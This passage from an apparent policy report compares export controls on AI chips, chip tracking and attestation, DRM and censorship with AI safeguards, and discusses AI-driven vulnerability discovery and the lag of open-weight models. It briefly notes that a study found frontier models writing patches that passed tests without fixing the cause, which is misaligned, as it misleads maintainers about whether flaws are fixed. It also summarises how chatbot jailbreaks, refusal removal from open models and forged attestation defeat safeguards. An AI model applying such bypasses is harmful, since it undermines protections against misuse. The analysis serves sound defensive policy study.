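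China remains far behind the United States in AI computing. By Epoch AI's count, 72% of the AI computing added since 2022 has gone to the US and about 10% to China, including chips China makes itself.

Smugglers also have to keep increasing their volume to maintain their share of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI found that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If the world's stock grows at the same rate, chips that made up 3% of it at the end of 2025 will make up 1.2% a year later and about 0.5% after two years. A decrypted film doesn't become less useful as new copies are made.

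However, a leak that is small as a share of a national total can still be serious. The chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 were comparable to all the chips that xAI, a leading US developer, had at that time. A single Chinese company with all of them could have trained a leading model, but dealers reportedly sold a few hundred at a time, which suggests that the chips were spread among many buyers.

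### Legal ways round the border

China has also obtained a lot of computing power without smuggling. Before the April 2025 ban, it had imported about $18 billion of H20s, equivalent to around 220,000 H100s in calculating speed. This comparison understates how useful H20s are for running models because it leaves out the benefit of their memory.

H200 exports could have added far more computing power. The Institute for Progress (2026), an American think tank, estimated that the January rule could allow up to a million chips, about four times as much computing as China could manufacture that year. But Chinese customs officials held most of them back. The Financial Times reported that only about 20,000 had cleared customs after more than half a year, although US licences covered more than 400,000.

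Renting chips through the cloud is easier than smuggling them, because the chips never have to enter China. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) calls remote access "a path of least resistance". Nobody outside the cloud companies knows how much computing power China rents. Cassia King's *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (2026) estimates between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. Even the lower figure is about as large as Epoch AI's central estimate for smuggling, so better border enforcement would still have left China with at least half of the computing power it got from smuggling and renting combined.

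Foreign subsidiaries gave Chinese companies another possible way to get chips. Quartz (2026) reported that after the administration stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule, some sellers seem to have concluded that a Chinese company's office in a country such as Malaysia could buy Blackwell chips without a licence. According to Wccftech, a chip industry source cited by Reuters thought that hundreds of thousands of chips might have gone to such subsidiaries in a year. On 31 May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) said in guidance that these sales needed a licence and that the requirement was older than the Diffusion Rule.

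The November rule is also meant to close the rental route. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. But two weeks after the rule took effect, Nanos and colleagues wrote that Chinese companies could still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

The rule has also affected legitimate customers. These customers say that Nvidia reportedly told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, that Dell and Supermicro told customers there that they could not deliver existing orders, and that banks suspended loans for some data centres.

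China's last legal option is to make its own chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading chip designer, to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% as much by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. Separate US controls on chip-making machines and memory are a major reason for this gap. Huawei eased the shortage for a time with a stock of chips made by TSMC, the Taiwanese company that also makes Nvidia's, but in 2025 SemiAnalysis expected that stock to run out within nine months.

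### Did the controls slow China down?

The main argument that export controls worked is that they limited how many advanced chips China could get. Nvidia had about 90% of China's AI chip market before the controls, according to Epoch AI, and Huawei cannot yet make enough chips to replace it. Of 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025, only two were trained on Chinese chips, according to CNAS. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money.

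Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told reporters in 2025 that export control "was a failure" (Tom's Hardware, *Export control was a failure*). He said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to about 50%, and that the controls had encouraged China to build up its own chip industry. At the same event, he argued that the US would stay ahead by spreading its technology faster (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Huang has an obvious commercial interest in this argument, but others have found evidence that the controls worked poorly. The Financial Times reported in September 2024 that Nvidia's chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the US, which is hard to reconcile with a severe shortage at that time.

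GLM-5.3 trails Claude Mythos Preview by about five months in hacking, which suggests that Chinese models have also stayed fairly close in quality. If that lag is typical, the controls have not stopped Chinese companies from reaching dangerous abilities, though they may limit how many people those companies can serve and how many experiments they can run.

Huang's remedy has had a poor test so far. The Institute for Security and Technology found that looser rules did not appear to have changed China's push to make its own chips, and the delays at Chinese customs are consistent with that. China probably wants to replace Nvidia whether or not the US sells to it, although the controls gave it a stronger reason to hurry. Nobody can observe how many chips China would have bought, or what its developers would have built, without the controls. There is good evidence that the controls greatly reduced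 China's computing power, but much weaker evidence of how far they delayed its AI models.

### Proving where a chip is

Border controls end when a chip leaves the exporter's hands. A chip that could prove its location would let the seller check where it is afterwards. CNAS recommended using software for these checks and making regular proof of location a condition of buying chips outside the United States.

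One method measures how long a signal takes to travel to the chip and back:

1. A trusted server sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a private key stored inside it and sends it back at once.
3. The server checks the signature and measures the total delay, t.

Nothing travels faster than light, so the distance d between the server and the chip must satisfy

d ≤ c × t / 2

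where c is the speed of light, about 300 km per millisecond. Suppose a server in Singapore gets a reply after 4 milliseconds. The chip is then at most 300 × 4 / 2 = 600 km away. The nearest large part of China, the island of Hainan, is almost 2,000 km from Singapore, and a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds. The chip is therefore not in China.

The real limit is usually tighter, because signals in fibre-optic cables travel at about two thirds the speed of light and cables rarely run straight. But congestion and slow equipment add delay, and each extra millisecond adds 150 km to the possible distance. An owner can make a chip look further away by delaying its reply, but cannot make it look closer. The method can therefore prove that a chip is near a trusted server, but a late reply doesn't prove that it is in China.

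This requires servers close to every legitimate data centre, and it works badly near China's border. Hanoi is less than 150 km from China, so a server there could rule out China only if the chip answered in under a millisecond. A smuggled chip can also stay offline and never answer. The seller would know that it was missing but not where it had gone, and chips that a secure laboratory keeps offline for good reasons would look the same.

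### Proving what a chip is running

Remote attestation applies the same kind of signature to software. When the machine starts, it calculates a fingerprint of each program it loads, much as a console checks each program in its chain of trust. A remote verifier sends the machine a random number, and the chip signs that number and the fingerprints with its private key. The verifier then checks the signature against the manufacturer's records and the fingerprints against a list of approved software. The random number prevents the owner from replaying an old answer.

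Cloud customers already use attestation to check that a provider has not tampered with a machine that handles their private data. A regulator could use it to check that a chip runs approved monitoring software, which might then report the size of a training run. A stricter design would make the chip stop working unless it regularly received a signed licence.

Attestation shows only which programs the machine loaded. If an approved program has a flaw that lets someone take it over later, the fingerprint remains correct. Attestation also depends on the key staying inside the chip, because anyone who extracts it can sign a false report from another computer. Location checks also depend on the key, since someone who extracted it could put it in a small computer in Singapore while the chip worked in Shanghai.

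### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's own system

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require a way to verify the location of advanced chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) describes three options in the draft: inspections of data centres, written statements from companies, and signals from the chips. Inspections and statements are weaker than signals from the chips, as the copied serial numbers and the front companies showed.

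The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had said privately, but never in writing, that they could do it. Nvidia did not answer the magazine's questions about this.

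Nvidia has already built something similar. Reuters reported in December 2025 that the company had developed software that could estimate which country a chip was in from delays in reaching Nvidia's servers. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) gives the name of Nvidia's monitoring product as Fleet Intelligence. The product is for customers who want to track their own machines. Customers choose whether to install such software, so a smuggler can leave it out. If the law required it, its absence would be a warning sign.

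The Chip Security Act was close to becoming law in early December 2026. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to attach three export-control bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed. The main one would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Senator Jim Banks says in *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (IANS, 2026) that legislation from Tom Cotton, who introduced the Chip Security Act in the Senate, was also included.

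Tracking may also reduce sales. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over claims that its H20 chips could be tracked and turned off remotely, as Fortune (2025) reported. Nvidia denied that its chips had such "backdoors". Even a hospital in an allied country might hesitate to depend on machines that a foreign government could disable. A remote off switch would also attract hackers.

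### Nvidia's limiter on cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia has already tried to block one use of its chips while allowing all others. In early 2021, Ethereum miners were buying so many graphics cards that gamers could not find them. The miners used the cards to repeat one kind of calculation for a chance to earn cryptocurrency. When Nvidia launched the RTX 3060 that February, it set the card to detect that calculation and run it at about half speed. It sold separate products to miners and later extended the limiter to other gaming cards.

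Nvidia said that the chip, its built-in firmware and its driver (the program that lets a computer use the card) checked one another, so nobody could remove the limiter just by editing the driver. Within three weeks, Nvidia released a test driver without the limiter. The company withdrew the driver, but people had already copied it.

Independent programmers then made slower progress. In August 2021 a mining program recovered about 70% of full speed on limited cards. In May 2022, about 14 months after the launch, the company NiceHash released a program that reached full speed on most of the limited cards. This was a class break, because any owner of an affected card could download the program. But on 15 September 2022 Ethereum stopped using mining, and most demand from miners disappeared.

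The limiter therefore worked fully or partly for much of the period that mattered. Take a card bought at launch and ignore the leaked driver. It mined at 50% of full speed for about six months, 70% for nine and 100% for the last four:

(6 × 50% + 9 × 70% + 4 × 100%) / 19 = 70%

The limiter prevented about 30% of the mining that the card could have done. This did little for gamers, who still faced shortages and high prices throughout 2021. Many miners could profit at half speed, and cards became easier to find mainly when cryptocurrency prices fell in 2022.

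An AI limiter would be harder to make work than one for Ethereum mining, because mining was a single, unusual calculation, while training a forbidden model uses much the same mathematics as training a permitted one or running a chatbot. A limit on how fast chips exchange data would be easier to enforce than a limit on what they are used for. But DeepSeek succeeded with chips that had slower connections, which shows that good engineers can work around such a limit too.

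### Physical attacks on secure processors

The limiter's opponents used only software, but a country or company that owns thousands of restricted chips can also open the machines. In autumn 2025, academic researchers demonstrated three inexpensive physical attacks, called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, on the protected areas where Intel and AMD processors isolate secret data from the rest of the machine. Each attack placed extra hardware between the processor and its memory. The equipment cost about $50 for Battering RAM and about $1,000 or less for the other two.

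WireTap and TEE.fail recovered keys that processors use for attestation, so the researchers could forge reports that looked genuine. TEE.fail also showed that a forged report from the main processor could undermine the protection of an Nvidia AI chip in the same machine. It did not extract the Nvidia chip's own key, which would probably be harder because the chip's memory is in the same package as its processor.

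Intel and AMD replied that they do not promise to resist attackers with physical access. That limit is reasonable in a guarded data centre whose operator wants to protect its customers, but it makes little sense for export controls, where the safeguard has to stop the operator. AI chips could adopt protection like the Xbox One's, which Microsoft designed to resist attacks by the console's owner, but a government that wants a large data centre has far more to gain from breaking it than a console pirate does.

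### One smuggled chip and one broken lock

To get 10,000 H100s into China, a smuggling network must buy, hide and deliver every one of them, and each shipment is another chance for someone to notice. A cracked game is much easier to spread because one person can copy it for everybody. Chips also fail. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted the work 220 times in 54 days. An owner of smuggled chips must handle such faults without Nvidia's normal support and replace broken chips on the black market. Border controls can therefore greatly reduce the number of working chips in China even if some smuggling continues for years.

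A lock inside the chip lacks this advantage, because a flaw that software can exploit could be a class break, unlocking even the chips that the US had allowed abroad because it trusted the lock. If the flaw were in the boot ROM, as it was in the first Switch, Nvidia could not patch those chips.

Even if attackers must defeat the lock on each chip separately, the added cost may be too small to deter them. Suppose they have 10,000 chips that cost $30,000 each, or $300 million in total. If a technician paid $50 an hour needs two hours per chip, the labour adds $1 million, about 0.3%. If the attack also destroys one chip in five, they lose another $60 million, or 20%. A chip designed to break when someone opens it could therefore deter more attackers than one that is only slow to open.

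Location reports can be useful even if the chips have no lock, because Nvidia can refuse to sell more to a customer whose chips disappear or stop reporting. Microsoft similarly banned modified consoles from its online service. Such reports might have revealed that 50,000 chips were apparently missing from Megaspeed's data centres long before the company had imported 136,000.

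## What decided the outcome in each case

Smugglers have to move restricted chips one shipment at a time, whereas one cracked copy of a game can supply everyone who wants it. The table compares the main cases on the five measures, as a first step towards working out which differences mattered.

| Safeguard | Time to first break | Cost of a break | Who benefits | How long a break lasts | Collateral damage |
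|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's firewall | Days to months after a new filter | Free, or about $25 a month | 1–8% of users, in estimates from 2010 to 2015 | Until the censor adapts, sometimes over a year | Limited, because the censor spares most addresses |
| Iran's 88-day shutdown | At once, by satellite | Up to $4,000 for a terminal | About 1% of people, on generous assumptions | The whole shutdown | Nearly everyone offline, perhaps $2.75 billion lost |
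| Russia's blocklists | At once, with existing VPNs | Little money, some trouble | 36% to over 45% of adults | Until the censor blocks that VPN | One person in five seriously hampered |
| DVD encryption | About 3 years | A few hobbyists' work, then free | Anyone with a computer | Permanent | Limits on lawful copying |
| Denuvo to 2025 | Same day to over 3 years | Scarce skilled work on each game, then free | Enough people to cost 20% of revenue after a first-week crack | Permanent for that game | Activation limits and online checks |
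| Denuvo since the general bypass | Hours | Each player weakens their own computer's security | Unknown | No general fix so far | Stricter online checks |
| Wii | About 1 month | Free software | At least 1.4% of owners | Permanent on many consoles | Hobbyists shut out |
| Xbox One | Over 12 years | Special instruments and changes to each console | Almost nobody | Permanent, on the 2013 model only | Low |
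| Hosted chatbots in 2026 | Hours, often in tests before release | Hours of expert work | Apparently few | Until the developer patches it | Low for most users, high for biologists and security workers |
| Refusals in open-weight models | Close to zero | Under $200 in 2023, then a free download | Anyone with the hardware | Permanent | Low, because users can remove the refusals |
| Export controls on AI chips | About a month, by a legal redesign | About double the normal price for a smuggled chip | Buyers of about a third of China's AI computing in 2025 | Until a new rule or a failed chip | Halted deliveries in four other countries |
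| Nvidia's mining limiter | Three weeks, by a leaked driver | Free, but full speed on most cards took 14 months | Most owners of limited cards | Until Ethereum mining ended | Low |

China's censors, Microsoft with the Xbox One, and Denuvo's customers until 2025 got most of what they wanted. Iran's government did too, but it did enormous harm to the public. Film studios lost the technical contest over DVDs but still made a lot of money. Refusal training in open-weight models has done worst, while Russia's blocklists and the chip controls have had mixed results.

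### Which features went with success

Defenders seem to do best when they control the running system. A censor or a chatbot company can change its filters overnight, but a developer can't change a model that people have already downloaded. The Xbox One fits this explanation worst, because it went unbroken for 12 years even though the consoles were in their owners' homes. But Microsoft could design the processor, which few other defenders can do.

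Patching helps only if the patch reaches what attackers already have. Blu-ray's licensing body replaced a leaked key within months and gained almost nothing, so Blu-ray is the case that least fits the idea that the ability to patch decides the outcome.

Detecting and punishing attempts works best when the defender can identify the attacker and few others could take the attacker's place. Denuvo's 2018 complaint against Voksi meets these conditions least well, because it stopped one prolific cracker but others soon took over.

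Iran showed that a government can block almost everything if it is willing to tolerate enormous collateral damage. Safeguards can also burden legitimate users and achieve nothing. The worst example was music, where companies put DRM on the songs they sold online while selling the same songs unencrypted on CD.

Denuvo was worth buying for years even though it protected games only briefly, because publishers earn so much of a game's revenue in the first weeks. But it doesn't help if a game is cracked on the first day, so Denuvo since the general bypass is the worst fit.

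The last feature is whether a break made once works for everyone. This explains a lot about cracked games and altered AI models, but it explains DVDs poorly, because a single program could decrypt the discs for good and the DVD business still thrived.

Demand helps explain most of these exceptions. Few of the Beijing students with free access to foreign news read it, whereas Russia blocked services that people already used every day. DVDs were cheap and convenient, and Xbox One owners who wanted to run their own programs had an official way to do it. A defender is in a strong position when it can respond after a break and few people want the forbidden use, although low demand is much less reassuring when one user could cause a catastrophe.

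These are only a dozen cases, and they differ in many ways at once, so they can't show how much each feature contributed.

### What happens when both sides spend more

*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines what happens when attacker and defender increase their efforts together. In its models of ground invasions and software flaws, these increases help the attacker at first but eventually help the defender.

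Take a program with N flaws. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, both at random, and the defender fixes everything it finds. Until one side has found every flaw, the average number left for the attacker to use is

usable flaws = A × (1 − D/N)

With ten flaws and equal effort on both sides, the results are:

| Flaws each side finds | Share the defender has fixed | Flaws the attacker can use |
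|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 1.6 |
| 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 8 | 80% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 100% | 0 |

When both sides search little, they mostly find different flaws, so the attacker benefits from searching harder. When both search hard, the defender has already fixed most of the flaws the attacker finds. If the defender always finds twice as many flaws as the attacker, the attacker's best result falls to 1.25 usable flaws.

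Ross Anderson's example of a program with a million bugs is at the extreme low-effort end, because even a defender who works far harder than the attacker finds only a small share of the bugs. Putting in more effort than the attacker helps only as far as it raises the share of holes the defender has covered.

Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together produce this pattern. Covering a point fully must make it safe, and the defender must be able to cover every point if it spends enough. Until it does, the attacker must be able to exploit the gaps. The attack as a whole must succeed if and only if it gets through somewhere.

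They think missile defence probably doesn't meet the condition that the defender can cover every point. Suppose a warship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, each interceptor works 80% of the time, and half of the missiles that get past would hit the ship. Ten missiles against ten interceptors produce one hit on average, while 100 against 100 produce ten. The ship can't cover the whole sky with interceptors, so the attacker keeps gaining as both sides spend more.

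The software model is also simplified, since it assumes that nobody adds new flaws and that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. If both sides use similar tools and tend to find the same flaws, the defender does better.

### Which cases follow this pattern

Tor's default bridges were few and their addresses were public, so the censor could block all of them once it had automated the search.

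Consoles also fit fairly well. The median time to first break rose as makers added protection, although hackers' efforts are hard to measure. Microsoft also made full coverage easier by keeping the Xbox One's boot ROM small. Iran's government reduced the number of openings much more crudely, by blocking almost everything. In the formula, both approaches reduced N, which can take fewer resources than raising D.

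Denuvo doesn't follow the pattern, because its protection times rose, fell, rose again and then collapsed when attackers found a method it hadn't defended against. Films fit the pattern even less. A player has to show the film to its owner, so more spending can't block every way of copying it.

Chatbots seem to be somewhere between software flaws and missiles. Developers can remove whole families of jailbreaks, but nobody knows how many remain, and a classifier stops only a share of the attempts that reach it. If 1% get through, ten times as many attempts produce ten times as many successes, unless the company bans the people making the attempts. The time experts needed to break the best-defended models rose from minutes to hours, but in 2026 it stopped rising consistently.

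The chip controls may still be at the stage where attackers exploit gaps. Buyers in China could rent computing power and use foreign subsidiaries as well as smugglers, and the US has only recently begun to restrict rentals.

More money doesn't solve all of a defender's problems. *GFW Technical Review 14* describes a Chinese censor with state funding, special hardware and a view of all cross-border traffic, facing mostly volunteers with little money. The volunteers can often respond to a new filter within weeks, while the censor may need years to develop and deploy one. The censor's mistakes also disrupt businesses and ordinary users, whereas a failed circumvention tool affects only its users. A bigger budget can pay for a better detector, but it doesn't reduce the damage from each wrong block.

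### AI finds flaws faster than people fix them

AI models can now do much of the searching for software flaws, for both attackers and defenders. The best models' scores on CyberGym, a test of finding known software flaws, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Attackers can download a model that is nearly as good, GLM-5.3, which scored 84.5% according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

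A well-organised defender can use such models to fix many more security bugs, as the Firefox browser's developers did. They fixed 20 to 30 a month in 2025 and 423 in April 2026, according to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). Claude Mythos Preview had found 271 of the 423, and Mozilla rated 180 of those 271 as high severity. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort. The models also repeatedly tried one kind of attack and failed, because Mozilla had already blocked it with a design change.

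Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues that "the defects are finite" and that defenders will be able to find them all. This is the high-effort end of Garfinkel and Dafoe's model. Mozilla had seen no bug that an elite human researcher couldn't have found, which suggests that the AI models were working through a backlog of familiar kinds of bugs. It also warned that AI-written code could become too complex for people to understand and could add bugs as fast as models find them.

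Firefox still had undiscovered flaws in November. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reports that the new model also suggested fixes. Some of the 81 flaws may be in code added since April, but they show that a stronger model can find problems after months of intensive searching.

Most software has no team like Mozilla's. In Project Glasswing's first month, Anthropic's partners found more than ten thousand serious flaws in their own products. Anthropic has separately searched open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public record of that search, of which only 217 were marked as fixed. Since September, the number of findings had grown by nearly 12,000, while the number marked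 as fixed had grown by 15.

Those 217 fixes are an undercount. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own dashboard listed 629 flaws that maintainers had fixed, whether or not they had replied to Anthropic. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the same dashboard showed 421 in September. So maintainers fixed about 208 in two months, which is much better than 15 but still very slow. VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, which may help explain its harsh reading.

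Many of the 37,966 findings may not be real or serious. Outside security firms had checked about 17% of them and judged 94.2% of those valid, including duplicates and flaws that maintainers chose not to fix. In one comparison, Claude rated 91.5% of the findings high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. The developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports, confirmed six as minor and had not yet assessed nine.

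Anthropic says human checking is the bottleneck. By early November it had reported 5,087 findings to maintainers, who had fixed about 12% of them. Some reports were recent, and others needed no fix. At the September-to-November pace, clearing the rest would take more than three years.

This matters because Garfinkel and Dafoe's model assumes that defenders fix every flaw they find. If they fix only a fraction f, the formula becomes

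usable flaws = A × (1 − f × D/N)

When both sides have found all ten flaws and the defender has fixed 12% of them, the attacker can still use 8.8 on average. If the defender fixes less than half of the flaws it finds, more searching by both sides keeps giving the attacker more usable flaws until both have found all ten. Better search tools therefore favour defenders only if defenders also fix enough of the flaws they find.

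### Automated repairs and the patch gap

AI can write repairs too, but not yet reliably enough to remove the bottleneck. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 repair six serious and complex flaws under varied conditions. They counted a repair as successful only if it closed every known way to exploit the flaw without wrongly changing how the program behaved. Both models had low success rates. They often blocked only some of the ways to exploit a flaw, or wrote code that passed the tests without fixing the cause. The six flaws were chosen to be difficult, so they don't represent everyday bugs, and both models are now several releases old. Still, the results explain why maintainers want to check each repair.

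A correct repair can also help attackers before it reaches users. Mozilla publishes the code for a fix before it ships the new version of Firefox, a delay called the patch gap. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could use these published fixes to build working attacks on six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each. KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026) notes that these were all the versions current between 17 September and 26 October. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview also built eight working attacks from 18 Firefox fixes and eight more from 21 Windows fixes.

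During the patch gap, attackers can still exploit a flaw that both sides know about. Defenders can shorten the gap by releasing updates faster, as Firefox has done since September (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026, *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*). But someone still has to install the update, which can take a long time for hospital equipment or factory machines.

Jailbreaks of hosted models involve the opposite problem. The company can deploy a fix for everyone at once, but there is no known limit to the number of possible jailbreaks. Both sides have automated the search for jailbreaks. The UK AI Security Institute did so in its attack of February 2026, and OpenAI did so in its tests of GPT-5.6. CNAS observes that the advantage has moved back and forth, and proposes monthly meetings between developers, CAISI and the National Security Agency to track which side is ahead.

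### Holding out until society adapts

A safeguard that will eventually fail can still give people time to prepare. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls this time an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). It lasts from when the first model has a dangerous ability until that ability is widely available.

The argument depends on two trends. Training the best model keeps getting more expensive, but matching any given level of ability keeps getting cheaper. A government that wants to control the most advanced models can watch a few huge data centres, but to stop anyone from having a model that can help with a specific kind of attack, it has to watch more people every year. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, by 2025 models that ran on a consumer graphics card were matching the best models within a year of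 their release.

Toner compares this to a world in which building a nuclear bomb takes less and less uranium. Eventually the authorities would have to monitor anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The Knight First Amendment Institute points out that even real nuclear controls have required decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. Those controls worked partly because enriched uranium is hard to obtain.

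Toner therefore wants governments to use the buffer to make society harder to attack. Against hacking, they could help power and water companies improve their security, build new defensive tools and plan how to recover from a major attack. Against biological threats, they could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment, monitor for outbreaks and prepare to make vaccines quickly. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already called for this kind of work alongside limits on the models.

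Safeguards still have a limited role in this plan. Refusals, classifiers and delays in releasing weights can lengthen the buffer. Better forecasting can also lengthen it, by letting people start preparing before the dangerous model exists.

### How far open-weight models trail

A hosted model's safeguards provide little protection once an equally capable open-weight model appears, so the lag between the two models roughly indicates how long the protection lasts.

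| Source | What it compared | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for models released through most of 2025 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| CAISI, 2026 | GLM-5.2, hacking | About 4 months |
| CAISI, 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall ability | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall ability | 4 months on average |

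The Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* based its lower figure on short tasks and its upper figure on simulated attacks on whole networks, which the Institute considers weaker evidence. CAISI dated GLM-5.2 by the American models it resembled. Epoch AI's four-month figure is an average from January to May 2026. The later hacking estimate from Epoch AI is for the newer GLM-5.3, and the tests differ too much to show whether the lag has grown since July.

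Public tests may make open models look better than they are, because developers can tune a model to public questions or accidentally include them in its training data. *How far behind are open models?* found that open models lagged by 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and by 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones, using 17 tests in all. A fair range for the lag in late 2026 is therefore about 4 to 10 months, with most recent estimates for hacking ability in the lower part.

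Open models are also cheaper to use. The Institute calculated that, on tasks both models always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6. The lower cost makes it easier for criminals to attack at scale once they have caught up.

Developers can lengthen the lag slightly by delaying release. Axios reports that Z.ai announced a two-week delay before releasing GLM-5.3's weights, during which selected security partners could use the model. Two weeks is useful for fixing a browser, but it adds only about 7% to a lag of six to seven months.

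Mozilla made good use of the time between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3, but many open-source projects, which had a backlog of unfixed reports, did not. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI makes a similar point about the organisations that use the software. He says a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital can't adapt that quickly.

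### Dangers that may outlast the buffer

The case for adaptation is weakest where defences take much longer to build than the buffer lasts. If a defence takes T months and the buffer lasts B months, society is exposed for

T − B

months. A software company that needs two months to find and ship its fixes can finish within a six-month buffer. A three-year programme to stockpile equipment and build vaccine factories would leave two and a half years of exposure.

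Biological weapons may be in that position. Britain authorised its first COVID-19 vaccine almost 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome, which was exceptionally fast. AI might speed up vaccine design, but trials, manufacturing and distribution would still take much longer than sending out a software update. An attacker could also choose a disease that has no vaccine.

Monitoring is also harder to replace once it is lost. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* warns that when people can run capable models on their own machines, nobody can detect misuse for chemical or biological weapons or enforce a model's safeguards.

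Preparation can still help. Protective equipment, better ventilation and early detection work against many diseases, so governments can start on them without knowing which one an attacker would choose. DNA screening can stop some attackers before they have anything to release. Even someone with good instructions needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Filtering dangerous biology out of an open model's training data could also lengthen the buffer, and in small-scale tests it has worked better than adding refusals afterwards.

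Toner accepts that a buffer may be too short, or the necessary changes too difficult, to prevent enormous damage. If AI advanced so quickly that several new threats arrived within a few years, Toner says, "I don't particularly like our chances". Toner also excludes the risk that AI systems escape human control, because people have no comparable experience of adapting to that.

Toner thought the buffer for biology had already begun in early 2025, when OpenAI said its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. If open models trail by four to ten months in biology too, they would have reached that level between the middle and the end of 2025. Nobody has publicly linked a biological attack to an open model, which may mean that the practical barriers are still high. But the published lags are for hacking and general ability, and the Institute warns against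 applying its hacking results to other subjects, so the time left for biology is unknown. CAISI found that GLM-5.2, the leading open model in June 2026, blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models it tested.
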